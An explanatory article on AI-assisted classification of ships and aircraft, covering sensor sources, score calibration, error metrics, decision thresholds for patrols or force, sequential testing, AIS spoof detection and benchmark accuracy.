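# Speed and accuracy in AI-assisted classification of ships and aircraft

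## How ships and aircraft are classified, and how speed and error are measured

AI-assisted classification of ships and aircraft uses trained software to sort objects detected by satellites, radars, cameras and sonars into types such as tanker, fishing vessel, airliner or fighter. Navies, air forces, coastguards and fisheries agencies use it because their sensors collect more data than their analysts can look at. For example, the models in Skylight, a free maritime monitoring service from the Allen Institute for AI, process over 1.9 terabytes of satellite imagery a day for 308 organisations, according to Beukema, Bastani and colleagues (2023) in *Satellite Imagery and AI*.

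A contact is an object that a sensor has picked up but nobody has yet identified. Detection means noticing that the contact is there. Classification assigns it to a type, and identification establishes which object it is or whose side it is on. Software can be good at detecting ships but poor at telling a tanker from a bulk carrier, and correctly classifying a ship as a tanker does not establish which tanker it is.

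### From sensor to decision

Suppose a 40-metre fishing vessel is working off a coast at night without broadcasting on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to report their identity and position. Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, images the area as it passes over. It sends the image to a ground station, Skylight copies it to its own servers, and a neural network marks whatever resembles a vessel. The network also takes in older images of the same water, because an object that never moves is more likely to be a platform or an island than a ship. Matching software then pairs the detections with nearby AIS positions, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. The fishing vessel stays unpaired, which makes it interesting to an analyst.

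The analyst receives a position and a small crop of the image, and judges by eye whether the bright spot is a boat. Beukema and colleagues list whitecaps, small icebergs and rock islands as typical false detections. If the spot looks like a boat, the analyst reports it, and someone else decides whether to send a patrol. Patrols burn fuel, so Skylight's developers tuned the models to avoid false detections, even if that meant missing some vessels. Sentinel-1 results take about five hours to reach the user. A fishing vessel travelling at 10 knots could be 50 nautical miles away by then.

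An aircraft goes through the same steps in minutes or seconds. An air-defence radar sends out pulses and links successive echoes into a track with a position, a speed, a heading and often a height. Software or an operator then uses the track to propose a type. The radar crew also sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An operator compares all this with air routes, flight plans and reports from other units, then reports to a commander, who may keep watching, issue a warning, send a fighter or fire. An airliner at 900 km/h travels 15 kilometres in each minute they deliberate. The proposed type can also be badly wrong. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) describes how a Patriot battery's radar classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile.

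In either chain, the machine may output a flag, which is a notice that the contact probably belongs to a category of interest. Some systems use referral, classifying the clear cases and passing the doubtful ones to a person for final classification.

### What each source can and cannot reveal

Optical images show shape, colour and deck layout, so they are the easiest for people to check. Cloud blocks the view, and ordinary optical sensors don't work at night. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, tested software that pairs ships across two satellite images of the same port. At Port Said in February 2026, clouds covered most of the ships that AIS could have confirmed, and the software found 9 of 30 true pairs. Some satellites can record lights at night. Each pixel of the sensor that Skylight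 uses spans 750 metres, so a fishing boat appears as a dot that looks much like a gas flare, and other data are needed to tell them apart.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can make images through cloud and in darkness, but they are harder to read than optical images. *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Detection Recognition, Identification (DRI) and Tracking* (2022), a study by everis Aerospace and Defence for the European Defence Agency, judged optical images better in general because they contain less noise, but SAR better in poor visibility and offshore, where hulls stand out from the water. Larger vessels are also easier to detect. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) reports a detection rate on Sentinel-1 images of above 90% for vessels of 50 metres or more, and above 70% at 25 metres.

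A radar track shows where a contact is and how it moves, but not whether it is friendly or hostile. A wartime US Navy radar manual, hosted on ibiblio, says in its opening lines on identification friend or foe (IFF) that the appearance of the echo alone is not enough to tell friend from enemy.

Light and radio waves travel only a short distance under water, so navies search for submarines with sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from engines, pumps and propellers. The rhythm of the propeller blades can hint at the type of vessel, but a single listening post can measure only the direction of the sound directly, not the distance to its source. Active sonar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender's position to anyone within hearing range. Layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound, and a quiet submarine may make too little noise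 for passive sonar to classify it.

AIS supplies a ship's name, but the name is self-reported and crews can falsify it. International rules also do not require pleasure craft, fishing vessels or warships to carry AIS, according to the Government of Canada's *Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?*. Paolo and colleagues estimated that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels, and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity, do not appear in public tracking. Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels were in areas with poor satellite reception, so many may have been broadcasting. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* also attributes gaps to devices that transmit too infrequently.

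Crews sometimes switch off AIS, for both legitimate and illegitimate reasons. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, found more than 55,000 suspected cases between 2017 and 2019 in waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Tuna boats switched it off near pirate areas off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. Trawlers off Alaska did so too, probably to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, though US authorities still tracked them through a separate system. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coastguard caught it fishing there illegally. Welch and colleagues could not confirm which cases were unlawful. A missing AIS signal is a reason to look at a ship again, but among fishing vessels it is too common to be strong evidence of illegal activity.

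Similarly, a valid encrypted IFF reply is strong evidence of a friend, but no reply means only that no friend has answered. Airliners answer the ordinary traffic-control query but not the encrypted military one, and pilots set the unencrypted codes by hand, as RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* explains, so they can enter a wrong digit. Transponders can also fail. Military pilots sometimes switch theirs off so that enemy forces cannot detect the replies, according to Asia Times. It quotes a speaker named Beissner as saying that a crew therefore needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before engaging.

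Engineers have tried to narrow the gap with Mode 5, the newer encrypted system. It sends a last query before weapons release that draws a reply even from a transponder on standby, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office. The query protects friendly aircraft with working Mode 5 equipment but not airliners, and DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* accordingly describes Mode 5 as one component of combat identification.

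### How a classifier produces a score

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, such as thousands of image crops marked "cargo", "tanker" or "fishing". The network turns each crop into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and outputs one raw value per class. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the correct class tends to get the highest value. For sonar, developers commonly convert the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and then treat it as an image. The supply of labels limits training. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) lists scarce and unbalanced labels among the field's main problems. It calls for better automatic matching of SAR images to AIS, which can supply a ship's type without a person inspecting the image.

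A formula named softmax usually converts the raw values into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If $z_k$ is the raw value for class $k$, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw values of 2, 1 and 0 for tanker, cargo and fishing give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw values to 4, 2 and 0 raises the tanker score to 0.87, but the ranking doesn't change, so the answer is still "tanker" and is no more likely to be right. The formula doesn't tie the score to how often the classifier is right.

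A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the contacts that score 0.8 for "tanker" are tankers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows an image classifier that was overconfident in both directions, with scores too close to 0 and 1. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) tested scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including ships and aeroplanes. The statistical test rejected good calibration even on the training images (p < 0.0001). These are everyday photographs, not naval data, but softmax works the same way on both.

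Developers can correct much of this. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides every raw value by one constant, chosen using labelled images not used in training. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found it effective for modern networks. With a constant of 2, the 0.87 above returns to 0.67. The correction holds only while conditions resemble those in which the developers made it, so a new sensor, sea state or mix of ships can undo it. Such a difference between training data and conditions of use is called domain shift.

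If a classifier's only classes are cargo, tanker and fishing, it will label a warship as one of the three, perhaps with a high score, because the scores must add up to 1. Researchers have tried other measures of uncertainty for such cases. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) compared several on SAR ship images and found none consistently best at detecting either unknown classes or ordinary mistakes. One popular technique runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It detected the classifier's mistakes about as well as chance. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes that analysts have limited doctrine for handling confidence scores (Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*).

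### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix sets what the machine answered against what was true. In this invented example, a machine looks for tankers among 1,000 ships.

| | Flagged as tanker | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a tanker | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really another ship | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real targets that the machine flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (90 of 180, or 50%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct (900 of 1,000, or 90%). A vendor could therefore call this machine 90% accurate, even though an operator who acts on its flags would be wrong half the time.

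A machine that never flags anything would also be 90% accurate here, since 900 of the ships are not tankers. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, which would be 50% for that machine. Others report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The machine that does flag ships has an F1 score of 0.64. Precision also depends on the share of tankers among the ships. If half were tankers, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 90%.

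The difficulty of classification also depends on which classes the machine has to tell apart. Sorting fishing vessels from everything else is far easier than naming the class of a frigate. Pierson gives an example from land vehicles, where "tank" is often enough for general analysis but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. The port-matching software of Castro Traba and colleagues uses only position and size, so they counted its pairs in two ways. A pair was "valid" if the two ships had similar dimensions and lay in about the same place, and "real" only if AIS confirmed the same ship both times. For one pair of images, precision was 0.92 by the looser count and 0.42 by the stricter one. Some pairs could not be confirmed because ships lacked AIS, so 0.42 may be too low. Anyone who wants to follow a particular ship still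 needs the stricter count, but the abstract gives the looser one.

### Four things called speed

Computing time per image is how long the software takes to process one picture. It is the easiest measure of speed to take but often matters least to users, who care about latency, the time from collecting the data to having a usable result. Skylight's latency ranges from 1.5 hours for night-light images to 5 hours for Sentinel-1, and most of that time is spent getting the data down from the satellite. Cutting the computing time from a minute to a second would save 59 seconds out of five hours. Latency does not include the wait for a satellite to pass over, which for Sentinel-1 was about 14 days in Skylight's figures for 2025.

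Processing images aboard the satellite addresses the downlink problem, because a list of coordinates is far smaller than an image. Castro Traba and colleagues write that this cuts response time "from hours to minutes". That is plausible, but the claim is based on data volume, not on measured response times.

The number of contacts handled per hour measures volume. In one week of April 2025, Skylight's four services produced about 245,000 detections, or nearly 1,500 an hour, many of them presumably repeat sightings of the same ships. A system can handle that volume even if it delivers each detection five hours late.

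The number of analyst hours saved depends on how people use the output. Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds to look at each of the 1,000 ships in the table, which takes a little over eight hours. Checking only the 180 flagged ships at the same pace takes an hour and a half. But the analyst may look more closely at flagged ships, checking AIS records and older images, and at two minutes each the 180 ships take six hours. The saving then falls from nearly seven hours to just over two, although the software and computing time are the same. In both cases nobody looks at the 10 tankers that the machine missed. A full account would also count the hours that experts spend labelling images. For Skylight's Sentinel-1 model, they marked 55,499 vessels.

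### What a fair comparison needs

Two systems' error rates are comparable only if both were tested on the same data. When everis Aerospace and Defence trained and tested one detector design, YOLO, on different sets of SAR ship images, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.89 on one set, but 0.65 and 0.58 on another. A buyer who saw the first result from one vendor and the second from another would conclude that the first vendor had better software, even though both used the same design. The task has to match too, since a detector that only finds ships will look better than a classifier that must also name their type.

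Researchers also need a human baseline to claim that a machine improves on people. The analysts should work on the same images as the machine, with the same side information and a realistic time limit. The correct answers should come from an independent source, such as port records. If they come from the analysts' own labels, every disagreement counts as a machine error, even when the analyst was wrong. Most agencies mean to keep a person in the chain, and a good machine can still make its users careless, so a useful test compares people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine. Pierson, who argues for much faster adoption, writes that analysts treat automation as merely advisory even when models outperform human-only workflows, but the essay gives no error rates for either.

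## When a machine flag justifies action: the decision theory

Whether an operator should act on a classifier's flag depends on the classifier's error rates, how rare real targets are, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory combines these using a decision threshold, the probability of a real target above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

### Deriving the threshold

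Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged contact belongs to the category of interest. The operator either acts or does not, and the contact is either of interest or harmless, so there are four outcomes. The table lists a loss for each outcome in two invented cases: sending a patrol to look at a vessel, and using force against it.

| Cost | Outcome | Patrol | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_{tp}$ | The operator acts, and the contact is of interest | 0 | 0 |
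| $c_{fp}$ | The operator acts, but the contact is harmless (false alarm) | 1 | 99 |
| $c_{fn}$ | The operator does nothing, but the contact is of interest (miss) | 9 | 1 |
| $c_{tn}$ | The operator does nothing, and the contact is harmless | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost of acting is $p\,c_{tp} + (1-p)\,c_{fp}$. The expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,c_{fn} + (1-p)\,c_{tn}$. Acting costs no more than doing nothing when

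$$(1-p)(c_{fp}-c_{tn}) \le p\,(c_{fn}-c_{tp})$$

On the left is the extra cost of acting against a harmless contact, multiplied by the chance that it is harmless. On the right is the extra cost of leaving a real target alone, multiplied by the chance that it is real. Solving for $p$ gives the rule: act if

$$p \ge \frac{c_{fp}-c_{tn}}{c_{fp}-c_{tn}+c_{fn}-c_{tp}}$$

For the patrol this is 1/(1+9), or 10%. For force it is 99/(99+1), or 99%.

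Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any two-class decision and notes that it can be right to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, use the same four costs to build a referral index, which ranks contacts by how much human review would reduce the cost.

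The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two differences, so doubling every cost leaves it unchanged. The agency therefore only has to decide how many wasted patrols it would accept to avoid one miss, without putting a price in euros on a missed smuggler. If it would accept nine, it gets the 10% threshold.

The costs need a common baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known loan dataset whose published costs make refusing a good customer worse than refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. A similar mistake is easy to make with patrols. A patrol burns the same fuel whether it finds a smuggler or a harmless trawler, so the fuel belongs in both $c_{tp}$ and $c_{fp}$. If the fuel costs 1 and a smuggler left alone does 10 of damage, then $c_{tp}$ is 1 and $c_{fn}$ is 10, and the difference is 9, as in the table. Counting the fuel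 only for false alarms would give a threshold of 9% instead of the correct 10%, which hardly matters. But with fuel at 5, it would give 33% instead of the correct 50%.

### Rare targets make weak flags

Suppose 20 of 10,000 vessels in an area are of interest, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 18 of the 20 and about 100 of the other 9,980. Of its about 118 flags, 18 are correct, so precision is about 15%.

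If the operator knows only that the machine flagged the vessel, $p$ is that 15%. This is above the 10% needed to justify sending a patrol but far below the 99% needed to justify force.

Sending a patrol to every flagged vessel is better than sending none, even though 85% of the patrols will find nothing. With no patrols, the agency misses all 20 vessels, for a loss of 180. If it sends a patrol to every flagged vessel, it wastes about 100 patrols and misses two vessels, for a loss of about 118.

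To make the flags more trustworthy, developers should usually reduce the false-positive rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision from 15% to 64%, while perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about detecting intruders in computer networks, where attacks are also rare among many harmless events. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.

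The classifier's score would let an operator treat a strong flag differently from a weak one. But a change in the mix of ships undoes its calibration, and developers often use far more targets than the sea contains. Elkan shows how to correct for this. If $b$ is the base rate in the developers' data and $b'$ the base rate at sea, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

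If a classifier was calibrated on data in which half the vessels were of interest, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 1.8% where 20 in 10,000 are. That is too low to justify even the patrol, which requires a probability of 10% and therefore a score above 0.98. This correction for the base rate assumes that only the mix of vessels has changed and that each kind of ship still looks the way it did in the developers' images, an assumption that fails under domain shift.

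### What a second look is worth

Suppose that an analyst examines a new image of each flagged vessel before anyone sends a patrol. The analyst confirms 90% of the real targets and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless vessels, and these errors are independent of the machine's. About 16 of the 18 real targets and about 5 of the 100 false flags pass this check, so precision rises to about 76%.

Without the second look, sending a patrol to a flagged vessel has an expected cost of about 0.85, the chance that the patrol is wasted. With the second look, over 118 flags, the agency wastes 5 patrols and wrongly drops 1.8 real targets at a cost of 9 each, for a total of 21.2, or 0.18 per flag. The second look therefore saves about 0.67 per flag and is worth taking if the delay and the analyst's time cost less than that.

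Delay matters little if the vessel is harmless and a lot if a smuggler gets away. If we count each escape as a miss and ignore the analyst's time, a second look is still worthwhile as long as fewer than about half of the confirmed targets escape during it. That condition is easy to meet for a ten-minute check on a slow fishing vessel, but much harder to meet for an aircraft.

In the force case, the second look alone does not change the decision. Even a positive result brings the probability only to 76%, below the 99% threshold, so the operator holds fire either way. A look has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision or justify a further look that might.

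*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), a standard framework in medicine, gives doctors two probability thresholds instead of one. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test first between the two. In the patrol example, the thresholds are about 3% and 41% if the delay and labour of a second look count as a loss of 0.2. The operator should ignore a vessel below 3%, send a patrol at once above 41%, and look again in between, so the vessel flagged at 15% should get a second look. As that loss grows, the middle range shrinks from both ends, and at a loss of 0.67 it no longer includes 15%.

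These figures assume that the second look gives only a yes or no. The look is worth more if the analyst can give a degree of confidence, because the operator can then require stronger confirmation for a doubtful contact than for a likely one. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that ignoring this extra value leads doctors to test too little.

### When the second look repeats the first one's errors

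The rise to 76% depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose the second look is another neural network that reads the same image and makes exactly the same mistakes as the first. It then confirms all 118 flags, precision stays at 15%, the expected cost stays at 0.85, and the agency gains nothing from the delay. Worse, the operator may take the agreement between the two networks as confirmation.

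Even partial overlap between the two networks' errors removes much of the benefit of the second check. Suppose half of the 100 false flags are rocks or barges that both networks misclassify every time, and the second network wrongly confirms only 5% of the rest. About 52 false flags then remain, so precision rises to 24% instead of 76%, and the saving per flag is 0.26 instead of 0.67.

A buyer could easily overlook this. The second network in this example might have a false-positive rate of 5% across all 10,000 vessels, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. But the rate that matters is its false-positive rate among the vessels that the first network flagged by mistake, which is 52% and can't be found by testing the two networks separately.

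The best evidence on how far errors overlap comes from everyday photographs, not ships. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured error consistency, which is how much more often two observers are right and wrong on the same images than chance would predict. It found that different image-recognition networks were more consistent with each other than different people were. Training data seems to explain much of this. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks of different design trained on the same photographs shared more errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different photographs.

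Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that the design of classifiers also affects how strongly their errors are correlated. They trained several kinds of classifier on the same small photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks (the usual type for images) were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds. The study used 2,000 training images and did not try to make the classifiers accurate, so the result may not apply to a finished product.

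People and networks make the same errors less often than two networks do. *LAION-C* (2025) reports an error consistency between people and networks of 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that they always fail on the same images. So a human analyst is probably a better second check than another network trained on the same ship images, though the analyst's errors are still not independent of the first network's. A different sensor should be even better, since a rock that looks like a hull on radar may be easy to recognize in an optical image.

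Adding more looks doesn't fix the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a paper about groups of language models, gives a general formula for how much the share of correct answers varies when $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$. It follows from the formula that $N$ correlated looks steady the result only as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

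independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten looks are worth 2.7 independent looks, and no number of looks is worth more than 3.3.

### Gathering evidence until a bound is reached

An operator need not decide in advance how many looks to take. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald invented it in the 1940s, and Alan Turing independently developed an equivalent, as Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, recount. After each observation, the operator works out the likelihood ratio, which is how probable that observation would be if the contact were of interest, divided by how probable it would be if the contact were harmless. The operator multiplies the ratios together as they come in:

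$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{of interest})}{P(x_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper bound, the operator treats the contact as a target. If it falls to a lower bound, the operator drops the contact. Between the bounds, the operator takes another observation. A contact that is easy to classify reaches a bound after a few observations, and an ambiguous one needs more.

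In the example, the odds that the vessel is of interest are 18 to 100, or 0.18, after the machine's flag. Each confirmation by an analyst with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18. One confirmation raises the probability to 76%, a second to 98.3% and a third to 99.9%. The 99% threshold for force therefore requires three confirmations in a row, independent of each other and of the machine. If the first check were negative instead, the probability would fall to about 2%.

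Moving the bounds closer together makes decisions faster but causes more mistakes. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

The guarantee applies to the average, though, and a single contact can take much longer. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that with poor observations the test can get stuck between its bounds indefinitely. An air-defence crew therefore needs a deadline, at which it must compare its current probability with the threshold for action. Observations can also do harm beyond the delay, since every sonar ping reveals the sender. *Tracking Time-Varying Multipath Channels for Active Sonar Applications* (2026) applies a sequential test to simulated active sonar and sets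 the bounds by weighing false alarms against delay.

A test that stops early can also correctly detect that something is unusual but misidentify what it is. In simulations with two kinds of unusual data, *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) found that a looser error limit made the test stop sooner and name the wrong kind more often, even though it was right that the data were unusual. Similarly, a navy might have enough evidence that a contact is not a fishing vessel but not enough to identify which warship it is.

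Simple versions of the test multiply the ratios as if the observations were independent. Successive video frames of a ship are not, because they show the same hull from the same angle in the same light. Treating five nearly identical frames as independent would put the odds in the example at about 340,000 to 1, but if the five provide no more evidence than one, the correct odds are 3.2 to 1. Ebihara and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the ratio while allowing for correlation between neighbouring frames. On three video collections, none of them naval, it was more accurate than rival methods and needed fewer frames.

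*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested on real ships a way to catch transmitters that broadcast under another vessel's identity. Every radio transmitter distorts its signal slightly in its own way. The researchers recorded these distortions for 35 vessels in the Bosphorus. At least ten days later, they checked new signals against the recordings, adding up the evidence over as many as 50 consecutive messages (two to eight minutes of traffic).

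With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the sequential test, which accumulates evidence across messages, caught 85% of the runs of messages from unknown transmitters, compared with 66% for a detector that judged each message separately. The sequential test was slower, raising an alarm after a median of 17 messages rather than 11.

The researchers also varied the bound. With a low bound, the median alarm came after about 6 messages, but 13.8% of the genuine runs triggered false alarms. Their chosen bound took about 16 messages and gave 5.1% false alarms. A much higher bound cut false alarms to 1.0% but missed 37% of the unknown transmitters. The errors were concentrated in a few vessels whose signals closely resembled those of known ships. More messages from such a vessel mostly repeat the same misleading evidence, and overall accuracy stopped improving after 50 messages.

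At the low bound, the theory guarantees an average of at least 21,000 messages before a false alarm, provided that the scores are independent and haven't shifted since the first recordings. But Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 108. An agency that uses such a test should set the bound from recent traffic rather than from the formula.

Even with a detector this good, most alarms would be false if few transmitters used false identities. If 1 in 500 did (the same invented rate as before), an alarm at the detector's working settings, with 88.8% detection and 5.3% false alarms, would be right about 3% of the time. That is too low to justify a patrol at the 10% threshold. At 1% false alarms, it would be right about 11% of the time, but this is a best case because the bound behind it was chosen using the test data.

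### Contested costs, unknown base rates and adversaries

The threshold is only as good as the losses assigned to each kind of error, and people disagree about those. A coastguard may count the fuel it spends on a mistaken boarding but overlook the hours the crew loses. In the force case, a miss was assigned a loss of only 1, which might be reasonable for a suspected smuggler. If the contact may be about to fire on the commander's ship, a miss could kill as many people as a mistaken attack, and equal losses would put the threshold at 50%. The law may also require a minimum level of certainty, whatever the estimated losses.

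Officials don't always have to agree on the exact numbers to reach the same decision. With $p$ at 15%, the flag justifies a patrol as long as a miss is at least 5.5 times as bad as a wasted patrol, so an official who puts the ratio at 6 and one who puts it at 20 would both send a boat.

Base rates are harder to estimate, because the people of interest are often hiding. The flag in the example justifies a patrol only if at least 13 of the 10,000 vessels are of interest, and few agencies could tell whether the true number is 10 or 20. Records of past patrols are a poor guide, because they show offenders only where patrols looked. Counting the machine's flags doesn't settle the question either, because a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1.18% instead of 1% would produce the same 118 flags in an area with no vessels of interest.

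An adversary can change the numbers on purpose. If smugglers notice that patrols follow up vessels without AIS, they can start broadcasting a false identity, which lowers the base rate among the silent vessels. They can also use decoys to draw patrols away from other waters, which increases the loss from each false alarm. If that loss rises from 1 to 2, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, and a flag with a 15% chance of being right no longer justifies sending the boat.

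Attackers can also exploit a system's maintenance. When Abdul Razak and colleagues reused their original bound ten days later, false alarms rose from the intended 5% to 20.9% because the signals had drifted. Resetting the bound on about five hours of new traffic lowered the rate to 5.3%. But the reset uses each vessel's claimed identity without checking it, so an impostor already transmitting during those hours would raise the bound and make later impostors harder to catch. The researchers had no such attack in their data, so they could not measure the damage. They suggest resetting the bound only on vessels whose identity someone has confirmed by other means, such as by sight or through a port authority.

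## Accuracy on test datasets of ships and aircraft

On test datasets, classifiers are good at telling a ship from a wind turbine but poor at telling a tanker from a cargo ship, at least in radar images. Published scores range from nearly 99% for sorting pictures of aircraft and land vehicles into five groups to chance level for naming ship types in radar images from an unfamiliar satellite. Much of this spread comes from differences in the number of classes, the mix of objects, and how the developers divided the images between training and testing.

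### Finding ships in radar images

In 2021 the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing fleets, ran an international competition called xView3. Entrants had to find vessels in Sentinel-1 radar images, whether or not the vessels broadcast AIS. The dataset, described in *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022), contains 243,018 labelled objects in 991 images covering 43.2 million square kilometres. The objects are so small that the boxes around them fill only 0.005% of the pixels. Entrants received 554 images for training and 50 for checking their work. The organisers used another 150 for a public leaderboard and kept 237 back for the final ranking.

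There were five tasks: find every man-made object at sea, find those within two kilometres of the shore, separate vessels from fixed structures such as oil platforms, separate fishing vessels from other vessels, and estimate each vessel's length. The first four earned an F1 score ($F_D$, $F_S$, $F_V$ and $F_F$). The length score $L$ was 1 minus the average relative error. The organisers combined them as

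$$M = F_D \times \frac{1 + F_S + F_V + F_F + L}{5}$$

Because $F_D$ multiplies everything else, an entry that missed many ships could not make up for it by classifying the ones it found well. The developers of Skylight, the monitoring service described earlier, came fourth.

| Task | Winner | Skylight | Organisers' starter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Finding objects near shore | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
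| Vessel or fixed structure | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fishing or other vessel | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Length | 0.70 | 0.73 | not attempted |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 0.77 would mean that the winning model missed 23% of the objects and that 23% of its detections were false. Near the shore, where rocks, piers and stray reflections from land look like ships, both figures would be 47%. No entrant developed a method specifically for this problem. The winning model took about 13 minutes per image on a single graphics processor, which was within the organisers' 15-minute limit and short compared with Skylight's latency.

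The winner's fishing score of 0.84 was well above the score of just under 0.5 that calling every vessel a fishing vessel would have earned. But the correct answers came from AIS, either from the type that the ship reported or from software that infers fishing from a ship's movements, and only 17% of the objects in the final test had such an answer. The score therefore measures accuracy on ships that broadcast, while the competition was about ships that don't. Paolo, Lin and colleagues note that fishing vessels that don't broadcast tend to be small, which probably makes them harder to classify.

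Many other detection results come from much smaller collections. The SAR Ship Detection Dataset has 1,160 images and 2,358 ships from three satellite systems. *Prompting Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Ship Instance Segmentation in SAR Imagery* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark for outlining ships in SAR images, but says it covers too few places and sensors. Its images average two ships each, so a detector has far less empty sea in which to raise false alarms than it would in a patrol area.

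### Telling ship types apart

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* measured how well networks identify ship types and how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar images. It compared six foundation models, large networks that other developers had already trained on big collections of images, in most cases from satellites. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to sort ships into cargo, tanker and fishing.

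The tests used two public datasets. FUSARShip provided 2,626 ships imaged by the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 at a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip provided 7,267 imaged by Sentinel-1 at about 20 metres. The table gives balanced accuracy for SARDet100K, the network that did best when the training and test images came from the same dataset. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| | Tested on FUSARShip | Tested on OpenSARShip |
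|---|---|---|
| Trained on FUSARShip | 73.4% | 36.8% |
| Trained on OpenSARShip | 32.0% | 53.2% |

When trained on FUSARShip, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on that dataset but only 36.8% on OpenSARShip. About 16 points of this 37-point drop are due to domain shift. The rest is because OpenSARShip is harder, as even a classifier trained on it reached only 53.2%. Domain shift had a larger effect in the other direction. When trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSARShip, the classifier scored 32.0%, which is 41 points lower than when it was trained on FUSARShip and no better than guessing.

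The network that scored highest after the move to OpenSARShip, at 45.6%, had ranked fourth of six on FUSARShip, so a buyer choosing by the FUSARShip results would have rejected it. Retraining the whole network, instead of only the small classifier, might have improved all the results.

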